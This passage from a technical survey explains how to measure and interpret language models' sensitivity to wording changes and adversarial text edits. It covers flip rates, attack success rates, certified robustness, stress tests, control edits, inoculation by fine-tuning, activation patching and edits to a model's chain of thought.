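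Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and for more than 25% in the two commercial ones. These shares are easy to misread, because the total variance shrinks as a model approaches 100% accuracy. A model that always solves 98 of 100 questions and solves the other two half the time, depending on the wording, has a brittleness score of 51%. A model that always solves 40 of them, never solves another 40 and solves the other 20 half the time has a score of only 20%, though its answers depend on the wording for ten times as many questions.

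The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. Wording accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, which Romanou and colleagues attribute to models having nearly mastered these tests. Guessing could have a similar effect on hard questions, since a guess may change with any edit.

Each model answered each version only once, so the wording part also includes any variation that would have occurred without an edit. A model that gets a question right half the time at random would look brittle even if no edit affected it. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat the wording part as an upper limit. Separating the two requires several runs of each version:

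$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{P,R}[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y\mid D,P])\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y\mid D,P)\big]$$

where *R* is the run, and the last term measures the variation between runs of the same text.

Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after every edit, and the order changed in 63% of cases. Six models form 15 pairs, and a reversal in any one pair changes the order, so 63% is not the chance that two given models change places.

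The rank correlations show the size of the changes more clearly. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation with the original ranking ranged from 0.63 for added line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. In a ranking of six models, the correlation is 0.94 if two neighbours swap places and 0.66 if one model falls three places. Most edits therefore changed the ranking by the equivalent of a few swaps between neighbours, while line breaks and quotation marks moved models further. With worked examples in the prompt, the rankings were steadier, with average correlations of 0.74 to 0.97.

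This ranking did not include the two commercial models. Averaged over the six benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 stayed ahead of GPT-5 under all 15 edits.

Romanou and colleagues also tested two open models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and on GSM8K, which takes free-form answers. Word changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score on HumanEval from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the altered words into their programs, for example writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs could not run. It is doubtful whether these edits were fair, since spacing and spelling matter in code. The validity check described earlier covered only the multiple-choice benchmarks.

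In Brittlebench, Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8% on the original GSM8K problems and 65.6% with added context. Zhu and colleagues measured 95% for the same model on a sample of unaltered GSM8K problems. A gap this large suggests that Brittlebench's set-up affected the score, perhaps through the prompt or the way the software extracts the final answer. Qwen3 32B fell from 65.1% to 20.5% with padding, which may have a similar cause.

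### Flips behind a steady average

An edit can change many answers without changing accuracy. One edit in *perturber* swaps easily confused words, such as "their" and "there". It barely changed accuracy on any model tested, but it changed about fifty answers on each, roughly as many from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the changed answers. The published examples from this work come from a multiple-choice test in which the software ranks the given answers by the probability the model assigns to them, instead of sampling a reply. The model may have been nearly undecided on many of the questions where its answer changed, so a small shift in either direction would have been enough to change it.

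Brittlebench offers a larger example, with a change to the instructions. Romanou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5's answers with and without step-by-step reasoning on 83,870 questions. Reasoning corrected 3,413 wrong answers and made 1,454 correct ones wrong, so 5.8% of the results changed for a net gain of 2.3 points. On the three most harmful word changes, reasoning reduced the average drop only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

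If an edit turns 50 right answers wrong and corrects none, the model has a weakness that developers can look for. If it turns 25 right answers wrong and corrects 25 others, the edit has not made the task harder on average, but users still can't rely on getting the same answer when the text changes in this way.

### Discounting invalid edits

An attack success rate counts every wrong answer after an edit, including those that are wrong only because the edit changed the correct answer. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, propose a stricter version:

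$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\text{edits that cause an error, keep the gold answer and escape a detector}}{\text{originals answered correctly}}$$

The detector is a separate BERT classifier that labels texts as altered or genuine. Gupta and colleagues tested five attacks on 19 models, using 100 items from a news classification task and 100 from MNLI, an inference task like SNLI.

TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. The success rate of DeepWordBug, which misspells words, fell by an average of 51.5 points on MNLI and 20.3 on the news task.

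Gupta and colleagues rightly conclude that earlier work exaggerated the success of attacks, but their measure combines two different corrections. It removes edits that change the gold answer, which fixes the test, and adds a detector, which changes the system being tested.

On MNLI, TextFooler's edits changed the correct label about 40% of the time, averaged over the models. If GPT2-XL was typical, removing those edits would leave a success rate of at least 55%, and the detector would account for the rest of the drop. The detector, which Gupta and colleagues trained on TextFooler's edits, also caught 40% to 84% of the valid edits from most of the other attacks on MNLI, but few of BAE's. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, though a real attacker might try to.

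A detector that rejects every text would reduce the success rate to zero, so Gupta and colleagues also report that their detector rejected 6.6% of genuine texts on MNLI and 0.8% on the news task. GPT-4 judged whether the edits had changed the gold answers, with an estimated error of 10% to 20%, so the corrected rates are approximate.

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, take validity into account in a simpler way. They tested six systems that check claims against Wikipedia, and defined the potency of an attack as

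$$\text{potency}=c\times\text{average error rate of the systems}$$

where *c* is the share of valid items, which they estimated by checking about 100 per attack. A valid item had to be grammatical and have the right label.

| Source of the claims | Error rate | Valid | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| No change | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Automatic rules tuned to one system | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
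| Synonyms and automatic paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

The paraphrases caused the most errors but had the lowest potency, lower even than unaltered claims. The hand-written rules were simple. One turned "*X* was directed by *Y*" into "There is a movie called *X* which wasn't directed by *Y*" and reversed the label.

Potency is accurate only if systems make errors equally often on valid and invalid items. They probably fail more often on the invalid ones, where the supposed right answer may be wrong. Since 66% of the paraphrases were invalid and the error rate was 65.6%, every error could have fallen on an invalid item. It is also possible that every valid paraphrase caused an error. The share of all paraphrases that were valid and caused an error is therefore between 0% and 34%, and 22.3% is only a guess. A tester who first checks whether each item is valid can count the errors on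 valid items directly.

Thorne and colleagues also score each system by its resilience, which is its average score over the attacks, weighted by their validity:

$$\text{resilience}=\frac{\sum_a c_a f_a}{\sum_a c_a}$$

Here *f*ₐ is the system's score under attack *a*. The system that ranked fourth on ordinary claims, with a score of 57.0, ranked first in resilience, with 58.7. The system that had ranked first fell from 64.0 to 51.1. The order of the other systems did not change.

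### Fixed edits and separate searches

Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that evaluators should search separately for the text edits that harm each model's performance instead of using a fixed suite. This finds weaknesses that fixed rules miss and produces new items, which are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

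Hou and colleagues' method, MaSTer, uses a language model to rewrite a mathematics problem while trying to preserve its meaning and answer. A verifier responds to each attempt, and the rewriter tries again, up to a fixed number of rewrites. A problem counts as passed only if the tested model answers all its variants correctly. This is a worst-of-*k* score, so it depends on how many rewrites the tester allows. Each additional rewrite could also change the correct answer by mistake.

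If two models are tested on different rewrites, their scores may differ because of how the rewrites were found. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that unequal computing budgets and unverified attack software can bias comparisons and make a model look safer than it is. Their benchmark covers gradient-based attacks, but the same problem applies to text. For example, if one model withstands 100 attempts and another fails on the 500th, we can't conclude that the first is more robust.

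A targeted search can miss failures that a random one finds. RobTest compares random typos with typos aimed at the words that matter most to the classifier. At a strength of 0.1, aimed typos lowered the average score to 60.0, compared with 84.5 for random ones. But random typos produced the lower worst-case score, 13.5 compared with 45.0. Chen and colleagues suggest that the aimed search tries too few words, so it misses damaging typos elsewhere in the sentence.

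A fixed suite may be enough for ranking models. Jia and Liang tested sixteen systems, and the ranking under AddSent had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking under a random approved sentence. AddSent's search lowered every system's score but hardly changed their order. This is one old experiment with at most five sentences to choose from, and a longer search might change the order more. Selecting new items against a single model, as described in the previous section, can certainly change the order.

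### What a mathematical guarantee adds

Testing can miss damaging edits, but for some classifiers it is possible to prove that none exist within a certain range. In Text-CRS, Zhang and colleagues calculate a certified radius for each text under each of the four kinds of word edit described earlier. No edit of that kind within the radius can change the classifier's answer.

The proof works for a "smoothed" classifier, which takes a vote:

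1. The software makes many randomly altered copies of the text. To protect against deletions, for example, it blanks out random words and shuffles the order.
2. An ordinary classifier labels every copy.
3. The smoothed classifier gives the most common label as its answer.

A small edit to the text changes the mixture of copies only slightly. If one label wins by a wide margin, a slightly different mixture can't overturn the vote. For insertions, which the software imitates by adding random noise to the words' embeddings, part of the guarantee is the radius

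$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here *σ* is the amount of noise, *p*_A and *p*_B are the top two labels' shares of the vote, and *Φ*⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With *σ* = 1, the radius is 1.28 for a vote of 90% to 10% and 0.25 for a vote of 60% to 40%.

The radius is easier to interpret for other edits. For a 50-word sentence, a synonym radius of 200 means every word can be replaced by any of its four closest synonyms. A reordering radius of 100 means the words can move up to 100 positions in total.

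Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and with a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of classifier, an LSTM (an older kind of neural network) and BERT, on news articles, product reviews and film reviews. With the best noise setting for each combination, certified accuracy averaged 90.2%, while unprotected classifiers had an ordinary accuracy of 91.2%. The 90.2% apparently counts any guarantee, however small its radius (the amount of change to the text that it covers). As the required radius grows, certified accuracy declines and then drops abruptly to zero. More noise extends the radius but usually lowers accuracy.

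The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the software can only estimate the vote. It labels 100,000 altered copies of each text to certify the result with 99.9% confidence. This is feasible for a small classifier but takes a great deal of compute for a large language model. The method also needs a fixed set of labels to vote on, so it does not extend directly to free-form answers.

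A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, whether or not it should. If a certificate covers the deletion of any single word from "the film was not good", the classifier must give the same label to "the film was good". Certified accuracy therefore rules out oversensitivity within the radius, but overstability can increase the score.

### What a fair comparison reports

Readers can compare two models fairly only if the tester gives all of them the same valid items, or the same budget for a separate search, and reports:

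- accuracy on the originals and on the edited versions, separately for answer-preserving and answer-changing edits;
- the number of flips in each direction, from which readers can calculate the drops and the attack success rate;
- the number of versions per item, and whether the score uses the average, the worst or a random one;
- the share of edited items that people or a tested judge accepted as valid;
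- each model's version, reasoning setting and limit on output length;
- how many answers change when the model answers the unaltered items again.

The last figure shows how many flips would occur without any edit. If Model A answered the 100 original questions twice and switched between right and wrong on 15 of them, chance could explain most of its 22 flips.

The tester also needs to give a margin of error. With *h* pairs going from right to wrong and *g* from wrong to right, out of *n* pairs, the 95% margin for the absolute drop is approximately

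$$\pm\,\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{h+g-\frac{(h-g)^2}{n}}$$

The drop is 10 points, give or take 9, for Model A and 9 points, give or take 6, for Model B, so the results can't show which model had the larger drop. If the models kept the same flip rates and their errors were independent, the tester would need about 12,000 matched pairs to distinguish a drop of 10 points from one of 9.

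## From a failure to its cause

Accuracy and flip rates show how often a model fails after an edit, but not why. To look for causes, testers can build a suite in which each test targets one suspected weakness.

### Sorting errors and building tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) worked with inference items like those in SNLI, where the answer is "follows", "contradicts" or "neither". They sorted 100 errors of a leading 2017 system by likely cause, then wrote rules that generate test items for six of the causes.

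| Likely cause | Share of errors | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading number of shared words | 29% | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis |
| Strong negation, such as "not" | 13% | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis |
| Missing knowledge of the world | 12% | None |
| Answer unclear even to people | 6% | None |
| Opposites | 5% | Replace a word with its opposite |
| Numbers | 4% | Change a quantity or add "more than" or "less than" |
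| Premise much longer than hypothesis | 3% | Add "and true is true" to the premise five times |
| Bad grammar or spelling | 3% | Misspell a word in the hypothesis |
| No visible cause | 26% | None |

The two added phrases are always true, so they don't change the gold answer. The published shares add up to 101%, and the six tests cover just over half of the errors.

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) later ran the same tests on three transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The table gives accuracy, and guessing would score 33%. All four systems are now only of historical interest.

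| Test | 2017 system | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original items | 74.2% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Shared words | 47.2% | 61.2% | 71.0% | 64.3% |
| Negation | 39.5% | 57.3% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| Opposites | 15.1% | 64.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% |
| Numbers | 21.2% | 56.8% | 63.9% | 64.9% |
| Long premise | 48.2% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Spelling | 51.1% | 79.5% | 83.5% | 85.3% |

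The scores suggest that the 2017 system was worst at opposites, and that misspellings and long premises were no longer much of a problem for the transformers, but negation still was.

The older systems' errors suggest a simpler explanation for their low scores on several tests, which is that they may judge each pair by its shared words. On the opposites test, about 86% of their errors were "follows". Each pair in that test differs by a single word, so a system that judges by shared words would make this error. "Follows" also accounted for 78% of the errors that the best and worst systems had in common on the numbers test. In other tests, added phrases reduce the proportion of shared words, and there the systems wrongly answered "neither" more often.

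Naik and colleagues expected the word "not" to make systems answer "contradicts" too often, but that error did not become more common on the negation test.

Models with similar scores can also make opposite errors. BERT and RoBERTa scored within two points of each other on the negation test, but 93% of BERT's errors changed "follows" to "neither", while 85% of RoBERTa's changed "neither" to "follows".

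Sorting errors by hand is slow, so *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to sort the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets.

### The argument from an edit to a weakness

The usual argument has three steps:

1. The model fails after this edit.
2. The edit changes only this feature of the text.
3. Therefore the model lacks the ability to handle this feature.

The conclusion is often too strong even if the first two steps are true, because a model that got the original right may have the ability but use it unreliably. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) separates failures that come from a model's basic design from limitations in particular fields and from inconsistency across minor variations. Of these, a flipped answer on its own is evidence only of inconsistency.

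The second step is the hardest to defend, because an edit always changes several things. Adding "and false is not true" introduces a negation, but it also makes the sentence longer and stranger. A control edit reproduces one of these side effects without adding the feature being tested.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Any change of tokens would have done it | A paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens |
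| The text is longer | Neutral text of equal length |
| The format is unfamiliar | The same odd format without the feature, or a little training on it |
| The item is broken | People label the edited items |
| The answer varies by chance | Repeated runs of the original |

The shared-words test happens to be a good control for the negation test. Both add an odd, always-true phrase in the same place, but only the negation test's phrase contains "not". The 2017 system lost 34.7 points with "and false is not true" and 27.0 with "and true is true". The negation may explain the difference of about 8 points, though some of it may come from the phrase being one word longer. XLNet lost 29.2 and 18.2 points, a difference of 11.

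Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis up to five times. One copy lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, but further copies raised it almost to its original level. If length had caused the drop, more copies should have lowered accuracy further.

Zhu and colleagues, whose study of typos appeared earlier, added neutral words to 500 school mathematics problems until each problem had as many tokens as its version with typos. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

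| Version | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 69.4% |
| Fillers such as "um" | 63 | 68.6% |
| Neutral words | 62 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard slips | 62 | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 68.2% |

They conclude that broken-up words, not length, cause the errors, but this experiment hardly supports that. Neutral words did more harm than swapped letters and only 2 points less harm than keyboard slips. The typos also did much less damage than in the main experiment, where swapped letters cut the same model's accuracy from 69.8% to 42.0% at the same rate of typos, so there was little of the original effect left for the control to explain. Zhu and colleagues have better evidence from a statistical analysis of 4,160 answers, where more word splitting predicted more failures even after they allowed for length.

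They also kept the edit the same and changed its location, swapping letters either in the part of a problem that the solution needs or in an irrelevant sentence of equal length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the harm from unusual tokens depends on where they appear. Some of the 21-point drop may come from swapped digits, which make the gold answer wrong.

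**Changed tokens.** In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers, so the first result doesn't by itself show that the model is sensitive to gender. Gender could still have an effect, since a difference of two or three points would be hard to detect with this many questions.

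The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit does. On one question about patient care, a small Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens to 14% when they changed 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each text until it had changed about the same share of tokens as the edit under test.

They used these matched paraphrases to repeat an earlier study that had found models sensitive to a patient's gender and writing style. They ran 120 comparisons, covering two models, four edits, three questions and five measures. The edit had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase in only 5 comparisons, all involving emotional language and the smaller model.

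To check that their method could detect a real effect, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. The repeated study used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed a weaker effect. In a test with 4,472 biographies, changing the person to a woman shifted Qwen3-32B slightly but consistently from "professor" towards "nurse", although its answer rarely changed.

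A paraphrase may be too mild a control. Romanou and colleagues found paraphrases comparatively harmless, and suggest that this may be partly because a language model wrote them. Random edits, a harsher control, lowered accuracy more than mildly toxic wording did in six of seven models in *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026). A drop in accuracy after rude wording is therefore not necessarily due to the rudeness.

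Yang and colleagues also ran the unedited texts repeatedly to see how much change arose by chance. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than the repeated runs did. But 12 of those 14 did not show significantly more change than a paraphrase did. Repeated runs can therefore rule out chance as the cause, but not a general sensitivity to wording.

A model can score badly because the test items are broken. Naik and colleagues had three people check 100 of the opposites items, and at least two agreed with the label on 86% of them, so wrong labels can't explain the 2017 system's score of 15.1%. Checking each kind of edit separately also helps find faults in the software that makes the edits. *perturber*'s test of whether its edits preserve meaning exposed two defects in its code.

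*LANTERN* (2026) reports that models cope fairly well with superficial changes to the answer format, but do much worse when the edit disrupts the logic of the options or removes the correct one. Unfamiliar formatting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the larger drops in performance.

When no clean control exists, a tester can record the side effects of each edit and analyse them statistically. For their edited programming exercises, Ismailov and Asanova measured the change in length, the edit distance, the share of content words lost, and whether the edit had added or removed a negation.

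### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may fail on a new kind of item only because its training contained nothing similar. To test for this, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, trained existing models further on at most 1,000 of the new items, then tested them again on both the original and the new kind.

| Result | Interpretation | Tests with this result |
|---|---|---|
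| The gap closes and the original score holds | The original training data lacked variety | Shared words, negation |
| Neither score changes much | The model has a deeper weakness | Spelling, long premise |
| The original score falls | The new items conflict with the old ones in some systematic way | Numbers, Jia and Liang's added sentences |

On the shared-words and negation tests, 100 training examples closed over 90% of the performance gap for ESIM, an inference model of the time. These tests had apparently exposed an omission in the training data that was easy to fix.

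ESIM also closed the whole gap on the numbers test after 100 examples, but its accuracy on ordinary items fell substantially. It probably did not learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules, based only on where the phrases "more than" and "less than" appear, label 82% of the 7,596 items correctly. The model could therefore score well without comparing any numbers.

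Training the reading system BiDAF on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap on Jia and Liang's questions, but somewhat lowered its score on the original data. Jia and Liang had found that a system can learn to ignore the last sentence.

A closed gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may have learned only to ignore one phrase. Naik and colleagues had already trained a simple system on extra items containing "and false is not true". Its accuracy with that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, but its accuracy with "green is not red" was only 49.0%. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the training and test items contained the same phrase, so those models may also have learned only to ignore that phrase. A tester can check for this by using one phrase for training and another for testing.

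A gap that remains after inoculation doesn't prove a permanent limit either. More examples or a different training method might close it, and a different model may not have the problem. ESIM couldn't adapt to misspellings, even when Liu and colleagues gave it information about individual letters, but RoBERTa lost only about 5 points on the same test without any inoculation.

Later studies have often found the third result. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), training RoBERTa on 100 to 300 edited items about tables made it more accurate on difficult edited items but less accurate on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) uses the method to improve question-answering models and discusses the risk that they learn the quirks of the new items instead.

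### Looking inside the model

Controls and inoculation rely on a model's answers. With an open model, a tester can also compare its internal calculations on the original and edited texts.

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) used 677 matched pairs of school arithmetic problems. They changed the names in 341 pairs and the format of numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They tested three open models and counted only answers that changed from right to wrong.

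They used activation patching to locate the cause of an error. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes numbers called activations to the next.

1. Run the model on the original problem and save its activations.
2. Run it on the edited problem, but in one layer replace the activations at the changed positions with the saved ones.
3. See whether the right answer returns, and repeat with the other layers.

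If replacing the activations in one layer restores the answer, the effect of the edit passes through that layer. Han and colleagues examined 60 errors per model.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → wrong, new names | 23.5% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| Right → wrong, new number format | 43.8% | 63.1% | 39.6% |
| Errors corrected by patching | 43 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
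| Errors corrected by the best repair | 12.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| Type of failure, in their terms | Localized | Distributed | Entangled |

The repairs were small changes to the models' activations or parameters. Patching may have corrected so many more of Llama's errors because, unlike the repairs, it requires the original problem at the time of use.

Han and colleagues also read off the word each layer would predict. On problems that flipped, the predictions for the two versions diverged about two layers earlier on average. They then calculated how often the difference grew from one layer to the next:

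$$\mathrm{CAI}=\frac{\text{layers at which the difference grows}}{\text{layers after the first divergence}}$$

The index was higher for problems that flipped, but it predicts failures poorly. Given one problem that flipped and one that didn't, it ranks the flipped one higher 68% of the time for Mistral and 56% for Qwen, compared with 50% by chance.

The difference in patching between Llama and the other two models is too large to be due to chance. The division into three types of failure is less certain because each type is based on a single model, so the study can't separate the type of failure from other differences between the models. "Distributed" and "entangled" also differ only in which component matters more. Switching off attention in one layer corrected 27 of Mistral's 60 errors, and switching off the other main component corrected 21. For Qwen the figures were 24 and 29. These differences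 could easily be due to chance.

The flip rates also look doubtful. If 63.1% of Mistral's answers went from right to wrong, it must have solved at least 63.1% of the original problems. Zhu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 39.7% for a slightly newer version of Mistral 7B on problems from the same collection. Different prompts or a different selection of problems might explain some of this gap.

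Zhu and colleagues also replaced parts of the models' internal calculation with the corresponding parts from the original text. Restoring only the attention pattern, while leaving the misspelt tokens in place, lowered accuracy in all four models, significantly in three. Restoring both the attention pattern and the tokens' embeddings recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. Typos therefore seem to damage attention and embeddings together.

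Another of their arguments is weaker. They conclude that the models' reasoning was intact because accuracy returned to normal when they replaced all the misspelt tokens with the original ones. But this restores the original text, so the model will return its original answer whatever caused the error.

### Similar outputs, different internal changes

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made six kinds of edit to 300 Wikipedia passages: random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffling. They tested four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models.

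With 30% of the text changed, random tokens and random words altered GPT-2's continuation by almost the same amount (edit distances of 0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the model gave each next token about a third as much probability, on average, after random tokens as after random words. Random tokens also caused the largest increase in the number of independent directions in which the model's activations varied, while character edits reduced this number in the early layers.

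They also used a control edit, which put random tokens at the positions changed by *HotFlip*, the method that searches for damaging replacements. *HotFlip* did more harm than the control in all six models. With 5% of the text changed, random tokens accounted for about 60% of the extra error that *HotFlip* caused in GPT-2, and the rest came from *HotFlip*'s choice of replacements.

These models are small and old, and the passages have no gold answers. Typos can also change the number of tokens, so some of the measured internal differences may come from comparing positions that no longer match.

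Even so, the results are evidence against treating each type of surface edit as a separate cause of failure. Two edits can change the output equally but affect the model's internal processing differently. The same edit can also act differently in different models, as the patching results for Llama and Qwen suggest. Conversely, very different edits, such as replacing a word with its opposite and adding "and true is true", may cause errors through the same reliance on shared words. "Add" and "modify" describe what the tester did to the text, so grouping failures by cause requires further evidence, such as the types of wrong answer, control edits or patching.

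### Editing a model's own reasoning

A tester can also leave the question alone and edit the steps that a reasoning model writes out. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) did this with nine open models, using 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved.

They cut off each model's correct reasoning at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made one of seven edits, and let the model continue.

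| Edit | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Add a correct step from another model | Harmless change |
| Paraphrase all the reasoning so far | Harmless change |
| Insert random characters into the last step | Noise |
| Replace the last step with a Wikipedia paragraph | Noise |
| Add a wrong step | Misleading |
| Add a false mathematical fact | Misleading |
| Replace the last step with the start of reasoning on another topic | Misleading |

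Von Recum and colleagues had each model continue every edited text eight times, and counted a recovery if at least five of the answers were right. Most models recovered almost every time. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. Early edits did more harm than late ones.

Paraphrasing, which should have been harmless, lowered accuracy most consistently. One likely reason is that it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". These appeared in 15.3% of sentences in ordinary reasoning but in 7.6% after a paraphrase. The other edits made them more common for about five sentences.

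To test whether doubt helps models recover, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each edit to the logic problems. When the edit came 10% of the way through, this raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points if the edit was reasoning on another topic, but by only 0.9 points if it was a wrong step. Doubt therefore seems to help a model notice that it has gone off topic more than it helps it find a mistake.

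Recovery can take much more reasoning. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the remaining reasoning by more than 50% in every model, and by 665% in the smallest. Paraphrasing shortened the reasoning by about 60% in only three of the nine models, although von Recum and colleagues say it did so in most. Four others had smaller reductions, and in the remaining two the reasoning became more than three times as long.

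The experiment also shows that recovery depended mostly on the model that finished the reasoning. QwQ-32B, a strong model, recovered 97.1% of the time when it took over the smallest model's edited reasoning. The smallest model recovered 67.1% of the time when it took over QwQ-32B's edited reasoning, hardly better than with its own (65.3%).

A tester can use the same technique to find where an error enters. Suppose the tester changes "twice as many" to "half as many" in the problem about Dr Shah's patients. The correct total is now 18, but the model answers 36. It may have misread "half", or read it correctly and then followed the familiar calculation. The tester can start the reasoning with "The problem says half as many" and let the model continue. If it now answers 18, it probably misread the problem the first time. If it still answers 36, the tester can add the next step, "Half of 12 is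 6", and try again. Each added step also gives the model part of the solution, so the tester needs a neutral sentence of similar length as a control.

High recovery rates on problems that every model could already solve may not hold for harder problems. They may not hold for other models either, since the small model in Madiraju's experiment with partly worked solutions usually failed to recover when a late result was wrong.
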